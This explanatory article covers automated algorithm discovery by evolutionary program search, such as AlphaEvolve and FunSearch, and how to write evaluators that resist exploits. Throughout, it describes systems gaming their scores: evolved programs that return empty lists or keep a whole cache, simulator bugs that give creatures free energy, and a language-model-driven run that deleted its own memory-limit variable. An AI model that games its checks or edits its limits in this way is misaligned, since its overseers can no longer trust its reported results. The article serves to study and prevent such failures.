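# What digital evolution shows about running automated algorithm discovery unattended

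## How evolutionary program search works and what an unattended run is

Evolutionary program search is a way of writing software in which a computer makes altered copies of a program, runs and scores each copy, and makes further copies of those that scored well. Early papers on the method date from the 1970s and 1980s. Recent systems, in which a language model writes the alterations, have improved on long-standing results in mathematics and on the scheduling of work in Google's data centres. One search can last several days and score tens of thousands of programs. Nobody reads most of them, so they are selected by score alone, and programs have often scored well without doing what the people who set up the search wanted.

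Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, point out that evolution needs only replication, variation and selection, and that a computer can supply all three. Replication copies a data structure in memory, variation changes the copy at random, and selection determines which copies have descendants. Programmers have implemented selection in two different ways.

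Selection can work in two ways. The first resembles horse breeding, in which a breeder who wants speed mates the fastest horses. An experimenter who wants a walking robot writes a *fitness function*, an automatic rule that might measure how far each simulated robot walks before it falls, and the system breeds from those that went farthest. In the second, self-copying programs compete for processor time or for storage space in which to write their own code. Some last long enough to reproduce and others disappear, without any target or explicit rule. Researchers use these open-ended systems mainly to study evolution itself. Engineers usually write a fitness function because they want a particular result, as do people who use automated algorithm discovery. Whoever sets up the search has to put everything that matters into the fitness function.

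### One turn of the loop

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a study of mathematicians who worked with AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind. It reports that a user gives the system a description of the problem in ordinary language, a first program, and an evaluation function. The first program has to run, but it can be crude. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the system, mentions single-line functions that return a constant. The system may change only the parts of the code that the user marks. It then repeats the following steps, often hundreds or thousands of times.

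1. Choose a parent. The system draws a program from its store, with a preference for high scores. In a *tournament*, for instance, it picks ten programs at random and takes the best of the ten.
2. Mutate it. A *mutation operator* turns the parent into a changed copy. Older systems insert, delete or alter instructions at random. Newer ones show a language model the parent, its score and a few other good programs, and ask for an edit.
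3. Run it. The changed copy is now a *candidate*. The *evaluator*, the code that judges candidates, executes it.
4. Score it. The evaluator returns one or more numbers. If the task is to find large graphs with a certain property, it calls the candidate to build a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size.
5. Store it. The candidate goes into the store with its score and may become a parent in its turn.

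Evaluation is often the step that takes the most compute, so AlphaEvolve lets users arrange their tests as a cascade, in which a candidate reaches the harder tests only if it did well on the easy ones.

A program's *lineage*, the chain of parents behind it, is usually short. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) covers 121 runs of 100 turns each on four systems of this type. The final best program was a median of six steps from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on competitive-programming tasks. Most of the effort went into branches that contributed nothing to that program. Because lineages are so short, a single edit can matter a great deal, whether it contains a good idea or happens to exploit a flaw in the scoring.

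### From random edits to language models

Researchers call the evolution of program code *genetic programming*. In 1994, for example, Bengio and colleagues evolved a learning rule for a network of four neurons out of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, as Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) note in *AutoML-Zero*. AutoML-Zero, built at Google, used a similar method to search for complete machine-learning algorithms rather than only a learning rule, starting from programs with no instructions. Each program had one part to set up the memory, one to predict and one to learn, and the search could fill these parts with 65 operations, roughly those of secondary-school mathematics. Random mutations inserted or removed an instruction, rewrote a whole part, or changed one argument of one instruction. Each turn, the search discarded the oldest program in the population, whatever its score.

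A search by blind mutation must test an enormous number of programs because good algorithms can be as rare as one in a trillion even for a trivial learning task, according to Real and colleagues. Their system tested 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core, and an experiment typically used 100 to 1,000 cores for five days. The low end of both ranges comes to about 86 billion programs. The search produced small neural networks that learned by gradient descent, the standard training method. In a further experiment on simple image classification, it produced programs that outperformed such networks by using techniques human researchers already knew, such as averaging the weights.

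A language model makes program search more efficient because most of its edits are at least plausible code. *FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023) announced a Google DeepMind system that used a language model as its mutation operator. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2025), which describes a rebuilt FunSearch for working mathematicians, gives an example in which only a small part of the program evolves. The aim is to find a graph with as many edges as possible and no closed loop of four edges. A fixed function called *solve* starts with no edges, goes through the possible ones in order of priority, and adds each edge unless it would complete such a loop. Only the function that assigns the priorities evolves. Whatever priorities it assigns, *solve* never returns an invalid graph, and a bad candidate just gets a low score. FunSearch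 used this kind of set-up to find the largest known *cap set* in eight dimensions, a set of 512 grid points with no three in a line.

AlphaEvolve removed many of the restrictions. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | a single function | a whole file of code |
| Length of the evolved code | up to 10–20 lines | up to hundreds of lines |
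| Programming language | Python | any |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on accelerator chips |
| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Benefit from a stronger model | none | yes |
| Scores optimised at once | one | one or several |

With these freedoms, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. For the previous 56 years, the best known method had needed 49. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. But the evaluator also has more to check. FunSearch's fixed *solve* function was written so that it could not produce an invalid answer, while a candidate made of hundreds of freely written lines may come with no such guarantee.

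AlphaEvolve often evolves a program that searches for a construction, whereas FunSearch would evolve one that builds it directly. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) uses evolved search programs as its standard way of finding constructions. Each candidate program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far, and its score is that of the best construction it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials, and every candidate is itself an optimiser of the same score.

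The method has since spread beyond the laboratory that developed it. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* describes the system as a coding agent for optimisation problems, with evaluation metrics that the user specifies, and there are open-source relatives such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. It is unclear how much the evolutionary part of the method contributes. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best one. On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 each, this matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. A variant that showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully matched or beat it on six. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact counts are uncertain. The choice of method makes little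 difference to someone who has to trust the result, because the simple methods also keep whichever program scored highest.

### Islands

A search with a single population can converge on one approach too early. Once one program has a clear lead, the system keeps choosing it as a parent, and the population fills with close variants of it while other promising approaches go untried. The usual remedy is to split the population into *islands*, sub-populations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) used five islands in their system, Vesper, and periodically sent top-scoring programs from one to another.

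Other systems exchange programs differently. Ellenberg and colleagues' rebuilt version of FunSearch periodically clears the half of its islands whose best programs are weakest and restarts them with programs from the other half. AutoML-Zero's processes send randomly chosen programs to a central server and receive random programs from all the other processes. AlphaEvolve combines islands with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts programs into many kinds and keeps the best of each.

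Some evidence suggests that a long search can stay too close to its earlier programs even when it uses islands. Ellenberg and colleagues ran eight short, separate searches for cap sets, at a total cost of $4, and the best reached 379 points. Two long searches at $25 each, with islands that restarted at different intervals, reached 370 and 349. The short searches also did better on a second problem, and on a third they tied with the better long search. Ellenberg and colleagues suggest that the language model may rely too heavily on its earlier programs, which it sees again in every prompt. This evidence is weak because there was only one long run for each setting.

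### The collected anecdotes

People who ran evolutionary searches had long told each other stories at conferences about strange results. They seldom published them, because a programming fault that ruins an experiment seems like a nuisance rather than a finding. To collect these stories, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic sent a call to digital-evolution mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and selected 32 anecdotes, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author, so the accounts are first-hand. The collection appeared as a preprint in 2018 and in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020.

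The anecdotes fall roughly into four categories:

- *Misspecified fitness functions*: the rule rewarded something other than what the experimenter had in mind.
- *Unintended debugging*: the evolved programs profited from a fault in the software or hardware that nobody had known about.
- *Exceeded expectations*: the search produced a better solution than the experimenter had thought it would.
- *Convergence with biology*: the solution resembled one found in nature, in spite of the very different medium.

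Most of the warnings for automated discovery come from the first two categories, and the third is why people run such searches. Lehman and colleagues think misspecified fitness functions are probably the most common source of surprise, but the stories were chosen because they are interesting, so they cannot show how common each source is.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel that Lehman and Clune also co-wrote, appeared in August 2026. It presents 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented, from reinforcement learning, language models and automated science as well as evolutionary search. In some, systems gamed their training signal or broke the intended limits of their environment. In others, they achieved superhuman play or made real scientific discoveries. The same kinds of surprise evidently turn up wherever a system optimises a score, not only in evolutionary search.

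### Exploits

An *exploit* is a candidate that scores well through a flaw in the score, the evaluator or the system around them, without solving the task. Other writers call this reward hacking, evaluation hacking or objective hacking. Exploits can arise without cunning, despite what these terms suggest, because selection only compares scores and keeps the program with the higher one, regardless of how the program earned it. If mutation happens to produce a candidate that scores higher by using a flaw, selection keeps that candidate.

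Lehman and colleagues observe that flaws are often easier to reach than solutions. A real improvement may need several changes that are useless until all of them are in place, whereas exploiting a flaw may need only one.

Suppose a company wants a better program for planning delivery rounds. The evaluator gives each candidate program twenty addresses and scores the route it returns, with shorter routes scoring better. The evaluator's author forgot to include a check that the route visits every address. The starting program returns a route of 100 km. One mutation improves the order of the stops and shortens the route to 98 km. Another makes a loop end one step early, which drops the last address and shortens the route to 94 km. The second mutant becomes the favoured parent. Its descendants leave out two addresses, then five, until the best program returns an empty route of length zero, which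 no program that visits every address can match. Mutation and selection produced this result without any intent to cheat. Anyone watching a chart of the best score would have seen steady and rather impressive progress.

The person who wrote the evaluator knows what a delivery round is and never thinks to check for an empty one, though the missing check looks obvious in hindsight. Careful reading beforehand isn't always enough either, because the only way to know what many programs will do is to run them.

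An exploit also spreads through a population. Ishibashi and colleagues warn that one inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search worthless. Dividing the population into islands delays the spread, but migration that favours high scores will eventually carry the exploit from one island to another.

Mutations made by a language model are no longer blind, because the model can draw on a broad knowledge of code, and an edit may target the evaluator from the start. Dharna and colleagues argue that large general-purpose models make the old failures worse. Ishibashi and colleagues found that more capable models produced exploits at higher rates when the task was to pack circles into a square. Both points concern how quickly exploits appear and how ingenious they are. The selection step is the same as before, and random edits would be enough to remove the stops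 from the delivery route.

### Unattended runs

An *unattended run* is a search in which no person inspects candidates between the start and the final result. Few AlphaEvolve users leave it completely unattended. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who started more than 2,300 experiments over three months. A full run could take several days and produce many tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. The mathematicians looked in several times on the first day, mainly to check that the experiment was still working. After that, they tended to check once a day or wait several days. They relied mostly on the score chart and the objects the programs had built, and much less on the code.

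Between two such visits the run is effectively unattended. A glance at the score chart hardly counts as inspection, as the delivery example shows. Exploits were a frequent failure in these experiments, even though a separate AI agent had scanned each set-up for known weaknesses beforehand. It helped to repeat runs, with the mathematicians launching an exploratory run, seeing what had gone wrong with the score, and starting again with a corrected version. Anyone who leaves a search alone for its whole length can't make those corrections along the way, and has to make them in earlier trial runs or build automatic checks to replace them.

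## Writing a score that rewards the intended result

An evaluator can compute a score correctly and still reward the wrong result. In the delivery example, an empty route does have length zero, but the programmer had chosen the wrong thing to measure. Experimenters have made this mistake since at least 1994, and several have described what they did about it.

### Creatures that fell and creatures that flipped

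In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in a simulated physical world. Each creature had a body of connected blocks and a small neural network that turned its joints, and the two evolved together. To get creatures that moved over land, Sims scored each one by its average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues, who include Sims, report that the search produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, rather than bodies with sophisticated limbs. Some somersaulted to keep moving for longer.

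Simple arithmetic shows why falling scored so well. When a rigid tower 20 metres tall with its centre of mass halfway up topples, its centre ends up about 10 metres to one side. Over a ten-second trial, that is an average of 1 metre per second with no controller at all. A tower that starts one degree off vertical takes about six seconds to fall, so the trial is long enough. Each extra metre of height adds half a metre of travel, or 0.05 metres per second, and a mutation can add that height by lengthening one block. Walking needs limbs, joints and a rhythm that fit together, and a creature with only some of these goes almost nowhere.

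Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle under gravity at the start of the simulation and rewarding only the movement after that. This removes the stored energy that the exploit depends on, because a tower falls before scoring begins and then lies still. A longer trial or a height limit would have been a weaker fix. A trial of 100 seconds would cut the 20-metre tower's score to 0.1 metres per second, but a 200-metre tower would still score 1. A height limit would reduce the gain from falling without removing it, and would also exclude tall creatures that walk.

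Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work with a different simulator, wanted to evolve creatures that jump as high as possible. Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally, the search produced a tall tower that scored well without moving, because its centre of gravity was already high.

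Krcah then changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had been lowest at the start. A standing tower gets nothing under this rule. Yet some creatures in the next experiments were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better than before. Krcah watched them and saw that they had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. Instead of jumping, they kicked their foot off the ground, fell head first, and swung the foot up into the air.

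The repair failed because the new score, like the old one, could rise with the length of the body. A better score might be the height of the lowest block at each moment. The flipping pole would then score close to zero, because its head is near the ground when its foot is in the air. But a tall creature could still score well by whipping its legs up towards its body, so that for an instant every part is well off the ground. A repaired score therefore needs as much testing as the one it replaces.

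### Conditions that nobody wrote down

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolution. Its user supplies tests, and a candidate's fitness is the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a program that sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers. The tests checked whether the output was in order. According to Lehman and colleagues, GenProg made the program always return an empty list. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so the program passed. Later audits of program repair found many more patches that passed the tests without fixing the fault.

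A sorting test needs several conditions to rule out answers that pass without sorting. Suppose the input is 3, 1, 2 and the test checks that the output is in ascending order. If the output must also contain three numbers, 0, 0, 0 passes. If every number must also come from the input, 1, 1, 1 still passes. A candidate has to sort the input to pass only if the test requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. People who write tests for human programmers can leave out this last requirement because a programmer knows what sorting is.

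*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a very similar omission. While a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every fragment of text in a *KV cache*, which can take up more memory than the model itself. The paper evolved programs that decide which entries to discard, and scored them by the model's accuracy on long-text tasks after the discarding. Two of four runs scored 95.6, the same as with the full cache.

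Both winning programs had kept the entire cache. A mutation had removed the few characters that cut the list of entries down to the permitted length, and the evaluator never checked the length. Poudel and colleagues restored the missing characters and tested both programs again, discarding 88% of the cache instead of the original runs' target of 83%. The repaired programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, while the best existing method in the comparison scored 70.6. In a later run, a program with the same fault displaced one that had reached 90.7 by actually compressing the cache.

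Lehman and colleagues also describe a case from lens design. A non-evolutionary search had found two families of designs that looked optimal. An evolutionary search then found a design that was twice as good and met all the formal specifications, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

Marc Schoenauer tried to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The fitness function was a standard criterion in geology, based on how the waves align. The search found layouts with very high scores, which delighted the experimenters until an expert looked at them. The layouts were chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks, which the expert said could not be a solution for "anyone having even the smallest experience in seismic data".

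The lens problem needed only one more number in the specification, a maximum thickness. The seismic problem is harder to fix. Very different arrangements of rock can produce similar echoes, and an expert uses knowledge of what rock usually looks like to rule most of them out. The experimenter would have to turn that knowledge into a score or restrict the search to plausible structures, much as FunSearch's fixed *solve* function could build only valid graphs.

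A measure becomes a worse guide once people start to optimise it. This general problem is called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and it affects institutions as well as programs. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective. The seismic criterion presumably worked well for geologists because they applied it to layouts that a geologist might draw. A search goes far outside that range, so a good record with human designs is weak evidence that a score is safe to optimise.

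### Penalties and rejection

Once the experimenter knows that the score is missing a condition, they have to add it. A common way is to subtract a penalty, making the combined score the task score minus *w* times the size of the violation. The weight *w* determines how much extra task score makes up for a violation of a given size.

Suppose the best valid candidate scores 100, and a second candidate scores 180 but breaks the condition by one unit. The second candidate's combined score is 180 − *w*, which is more than 100 for any *w* below 80. At *w* = 50, it scores 130 and becomes the favoured parent.

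A weight slightly above 80 is enough only for this one violator. In general, *w* has to exceed the gain per unit of violation for every candidate the search might reach, and that ratio can be very high when the violation is small. A candidate that scores 104 with a violation of 0.02 gains 4 points, or 200 per unit of violation, so it wins at any *w* below 200. The table compares four ways of scoring the same candidates.

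| Candidate | Task score | Violation | Score at *w* = 50 | Score at *w* = 100 | Outright rejection | Valid candidates first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Large violation | 180 | 1 | 130 | 80 | rejected | −1 |
| Small violation | 104 | 0.02 | 103 | 102 | rejected | −0.02 |

The weight needed also changes during a run. Early on, when the best valid candidate scores only 40, the 180-point violator outscores it at any *w* below 140. If task scores lie between 0 and a known maximum *M*, and no violation is smaller than some amount *p*, then any *w* above *M*/*p* guarantees that every violator scores below zero. For *M* = 200 and *p* = 0.02, that requires a weight above 10,000.

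Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of advice for AlphaEvolve users, warns that the system may discover that ignoring a constraint raises the score. The page recommends a substantially higher penalty weight. If the violations continue, it recommends adding a sentence to the problem description saying that solutions that violate the constraint are invalid whatever their score. That sentence can influence only the language model that writes the edits. If the evaluator still gives the top score to a solution that violates the constraint, selection will keep it.

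Sums of several sub-scores have a similar weakness, because the search may raise whichever part is easiest to raise and neglect the others. Google Cloud suggests lowering the weight of that part and allowing two or three trial runs to find a good value, but changing weights may not be enough. For example, if a score adds accuracy in per cent to answers per millisecond, a sound program might get 98 + 20 = 118, and a program that always returns the same answer might get 10 + 900 = 910. With a tenth of the weight on speed, both get 100, and a slightly faster version of the useless program would still win. It is safer to count speed only for programs that are at least, say, 97% accurate.

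Poudel and colleagues chose outright rejection, so no gain in the task score can offset a violation. Their evaluator now treats a program's output as invalid, rather than low quality, if the program keeps the wrong number of cache entries. Rejection suits this case because any program can easily return the right number of entries, and the starting program already does.

Rejecting invalid candidates works badly when valid ones are rare, because the score doesn't show which invalid candidates are close to valid. One of the mathematicians whom Bäuerle and colleagues followed had this difficulty with a problem about slicing edges with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts through a high-dimensional space) as possible. AlphaEvolve easily reached the obvious solution and then had nothing to guide it further. The mathematician considered giving credit for slicing most of the edges but warned that "the 99%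 case is very different from the 100% case". A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a fairly high penalty for missed edges, which would let the search move through incomplete solutions while still favoring complete ones.

The last column of the table shows a way to keep this guidance without choosing a weight. The evaluator gives a valid candidate its task score, which is never negative, and gives an invalid candidate minus the size of its violation. Every valid candidate therefore scores higher than every invalid one, and among invalid candidates, smaller violations score higher. However, this method ignores how well an invalid candidate does the task, so it may lead the search to a valid but mediocre design.

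In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026) used AlphaEvolve with both kinds of condition. One problem involved Latin squares, grids in which each symbol occurs once in every row and column. Each square has a positive or negative sign. Bérczi wanted a rule that turns a square into another of the opposite sign and gives back the original when applied twice. A candidate got a very low score if it broke the Latin property or failed to give back the original. For the other candidates, the score depended most on the share of squares whose sign changed. A rule that changes nothing meets both hard conditions, so Bérczi also added a term that penalized leaving squares unchanged.

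In another of Bérczi's problems, the search had to arrange vectors in a 5 × 5 grid so that the vectors in each column were independent of one another. Success earned 1 point. Because success was rare at first, a candidate also gained 0.06 for completing a column and lost 0.12 for breaking a complete one. Anyone who sets such rewards should check whether a candidate can gain by collecting them repeatedly. Here it can't, because breaking a column and completing it again loses 0.06 overall. Four complete columns earn 0.24, well below the 1 point for success.

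*Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a guide to AI-driven research on computer systems, similarly recommends giving partial credit through precise scores that change smoothly, so that the search can detect small improvements. It also describes a run in which the language model could rewrite the whole program file and deleted the variable that held the graphics processor's memory limit. Such limits belong in the evaluator, where candidate programs can't edit them.

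### When a stand-in score is safe to optimise

Nearly every score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the experimenter wants. Skalse and colleagues asked under what conditions optimising a proxy can never make the true result worse. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a *policy* chooses actions in an environment and collects rewards. The value *J* of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, usually with less weight on later rewards. In a program search, a candidate corresponds to a policy and its score to the policy's value.

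They call two reward functions *hackable*, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

In words, the two reward functions rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. If there is no such pair, they are *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because it never scores one set of clean rooms above another that the owner values more. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen (1 point to 0), although the owner values the bedroom and kitchen more (2 points to 1). Omitting rooms is harmless here as long as the omitted rooms together are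 worth no more than any single room the proxy counts.

A reward function is *trivial* if it gives all the policies the same value, and two reward functions are *equivalent* if they put the policies in the same order. Their main theorem says that if the set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are non-trivial and unhackable on it are equivalent. Roughly, a set is open if slightly shifting the action probabilities of any policy in it, in any direction, gives another policy in the set. The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all reachable, a finite number of actions, at least two, and a reward that depends only on the current step. Under these conditions, a proxy that orders policies at all differently from the true reward is either useless or hackable. This holds even among nearly optimal policies.

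A policy's value is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward for that action in that state. If two non-trivial reward functions rank the policies differently, they weight these frequencies differently, so some change in the frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. An open set of policies has room for a small change of this kind, and the two reward functions rank the policies before and after it in opposite orders.

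A program search compares a finite number of programs, so that step may not be possible, and the theorem doesn't apply directly. Skalse and colleagues proved a more hopeful result for finite sets, that any true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this second theorem. The corrected condition is that the policies' action frequencies, plotted as points, must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a weighted sum can only rise, fall or stay constant, so the proxy's ordering of the policies can't differ only partly from the true reward's.

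The mathematics proves neither that every program search must end in an exploit nor that a particular score is safe. The proof for finite sets starts from the true reward and changes it gradually until two policies tie, but an experimenter who could compute the true reward would hardly need a proxy. A run with 10,000 candidates contains about 50 million pairs, and one pair in the wrong order is enough to make a score hackable.

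The definition is also too strict to predict what a search will do, because it counts reversed pairs even among poor candidates that selection would soon drop. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. In a program search, the starting program can serve as the reference, so the test is whether the winning program is worse than the starting one. In the delivery company's case it was,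 because an empty route is worse than a 100 km route that visits every address.

### Writing the cheapest cheat first

Since theory can't certify a score, the experimenter has to attack it before the search does. The following steps need little computing time.

1. **State the unwritten knowledge.** Lehman and colleagues observe that experts often fail to exclude a solution because it is too ridiculous to occur to them. A request for a list of constraints will therefore miss some. It helps to show an expert absurd designs and ask what is wrong with them. One can produce these by taking each quantity that the search may change and setting it to zero, then to a thousand times its usual value. A lens 20 metres thick would turn up quickly this way.
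2. **Write the cheapest cheat.** This is the program that someone would write in five minutes to get the score without doing the work. Good first attempts return nothing, return the input unchanged, give a fixed answer, or keep everything that they should discard. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), on training a model for machine-learning engineering, contains another. Small models took the sample submission that came with a task, shuffled it at random and handed it in.
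3. **Score the cheat.** It should go through the same evaluator that the run will use and come out well below the starting program. A cheat that beats the starting program is a likely parent as soon as a mutation produces it. A cheat that scores only slightly below is still a risk if the real task is hard, because it may be the best that the search can easily reach. The developers of Frontis-MA1 had a second model check each program for such tricks before running it. Programs that failed the check got a fixed reward of −0.5.
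4. **Repair the score and try every cheat again.** The list should include cheats that an earlier version of the score already ruled out, since a later change can let them back in.

These steps would probably have caught the empty list, the full cache and the standing tower. Few people would have thought of the somersaulting pole, and the experimenter needs trial runs to find exploits of that kind. Bérczi ran about ten experiments for each problem, each lasting from a few hours to two days, and found several short runs essential for closing loopholes in the score. The experimenter can add any exploit found in a trial run to the list of cheats for the next version.

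## Testing the simulator and the scoring code for faults

An experimenter can choose the right measure and still get a wrong number if the code that computes it has a fault. Suppose the delivery company's evaluator does check that a route visits every address, but its distance calculation returns zero for extremely long routes. The fault does no harm while only human planners use the code, but an automated search is likely to find it.

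### Simulated physics

After evolving creatures that fell over, Karl Sims tried to evolve swimmers. His simulator used Euler's method, which advances the world in small time steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. Lehman and colleagues report that this worked well for ordinary movement but let errors build up when something moved fast. Some creatures twitched small parts of their bodies quickly and gained free energy from the errors, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

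A weight on a frictionless spring shows where such energy comes from. Its true energy is constant and proportional to *v*² + ω²*x*², where *x* is the displacement, *v* the velocity, and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. In a step of length Δ*t*, Euler's method changes *x* to *x* + *v*Δ*t* and *v* to *v* − ω²*x*Δ*t*. Each step therefore multiplies the energy by exactly 1 + ω²Δ*t*². If the step is 0.01 seconds and the weight swings about once every six seconds (ω = 1), the energy grows by 1% per second, which is hardly noticeable. At about three swings per second (ω = 20), it grows fiftyfold every second.

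An experimenter can test for this fault by rerunning each new best candidate with a shorter step and rejecting it if the score changes much. By the same arithmetic, halving the step reduces the fiftyfold growth to about sevenfold, whereas a creature that really swims should move at nearly the same speed as before.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that, to save computation, used short time steps for bodies with many cells, which it treated as less stable, and longer steps for bodies with few. The search produced robots of only a few cells, and their time steps were so long that their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the robots upward to correct the overlap, which gave them energy that their muscles had not supplied and made them vibrate and drift swiftly across the ground.

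Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated the time step. The underlying mistake was letting a candidate's design determine how accurately the simulator measured it. Any setting that trades accuracy for speed should depend only on things that candidates can't change.

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software sets the pressure on the two drums attached to the cable. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They braked so hard that the force became too large for the computer to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero. (A whole number stored in 16 bits can't exceed 65,535, for example, and adding 1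 to that gives 0.) The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot, and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have destroyed them all. Feldt could have found the fault beforehand by raising the pressure step by step to an unrealistically high value and checking that the calculated force never fell.

William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow molecules called buckyballs. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space, where the model gave a very low energy. After the physicists corrected the model to forbid this, the search found another low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. They had presumably tested the model on arrangements that occur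 in nature. A model like this should have a stated range of validity, such as a minimum distance between atoms, and the evaluator should reject any candidate outside that range.

Software that people have used for a long time can still contain unknown bugs. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved players for the Atari game *Q\*bert*, in which a character hops around a pyramid of platforms. One player completed the first level with a particular sequence of moves, after which the game failed to go on to the next. The platforms blinked, and the player collected points for as long as the experiment allowed. It scored nearly a million, while the best published score had been about 24,000. The game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times. People had played the game for decades, but even its original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about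 the bug.

A fault can also make a task harder, and it may stay hidden because the search works around it. After David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen changed a robot arm simulator, evolving controllers for the arm took five times as long. The change had disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved controllers turned the robot anyway, by moving the elbow slowly away from the target and whipping it back. Because they succeeded, the final score alone would not have revealed the fault.

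### Conditions at infinitely many points

Evaluators for mathematical problems contain no simulated physics, but many have a similar weakness. A condition such as positivity may have to hold at infinitely many points, and a program can test only some of them. Georgiev and colleagues use the term *leaky verifier* for an evaluator that accepts false solutions, whether for this reason or another.

Suppose a function *f* must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it only at the grid points 0, *h*, 2*h*, and so on. The function cos(2π*x*/*h*) equals 1 at every grid point, so it passes, but it is negative in the middle half of every interval between grid points. The evaluator would reject this function on a finer grid, but the same formula with the new spacing in place of *h* would pass.

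The usual repair uses a bound *L* on the steepness of *f*, whether it is rising or falling. Every *x* lies within *h*/2 of a grid point, so *f*(*x*) can be at most *Lh*/2 lower than the value there. An evaluator that requires *f* to be at least *Lh*/2 at every grid point therefore guarantees that *f* is never negative. With *L* = 10 and *h* = 0.01, the required value is 0.05. The cosine's steepest slope is 2π/*h*, so it would have to be at least π at the grid points, but it is only 1 there.

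The limit *L* must come from a proof rather than from slopes measured at the grid points, because the cosine's slope is zero at all of them. For example, if every candidate is a sum of terms *a*ₖcos(*kx*), its slope can't exceed the sum of *k*|*a*ₖ|, which the evaluator can compute from the coefficients. The repair also rejects valid functions that come close to zero. A grid ten times finer lowers the required value to 0.005 but takes ten times as much computation.

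Testing at random points is an alternative that takes less computation. The cosine fails at each random point with probability one half, so it would pass 20 of them about once in a million attempts. However, a function that is negative on only a thousandth of the range passes 20 random points 98% of the time. If such narrow dips improve the score, the search will tend to favor functions that have them.

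Georgiev and colleagues used a limit on slopes to repair one of their scores. The problem involved graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. A graph's *edge density* is the share of all possible edges that it contains, and its *triangle density* is the share of all possible triangles. AlphaEvolve had to find the lowest possible triangle density for every edge density by supplying 100 lists of numbers, each describing a very large graph. The evaluator used the two densities to plot each graph as a point, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. Smaller areas scored better.

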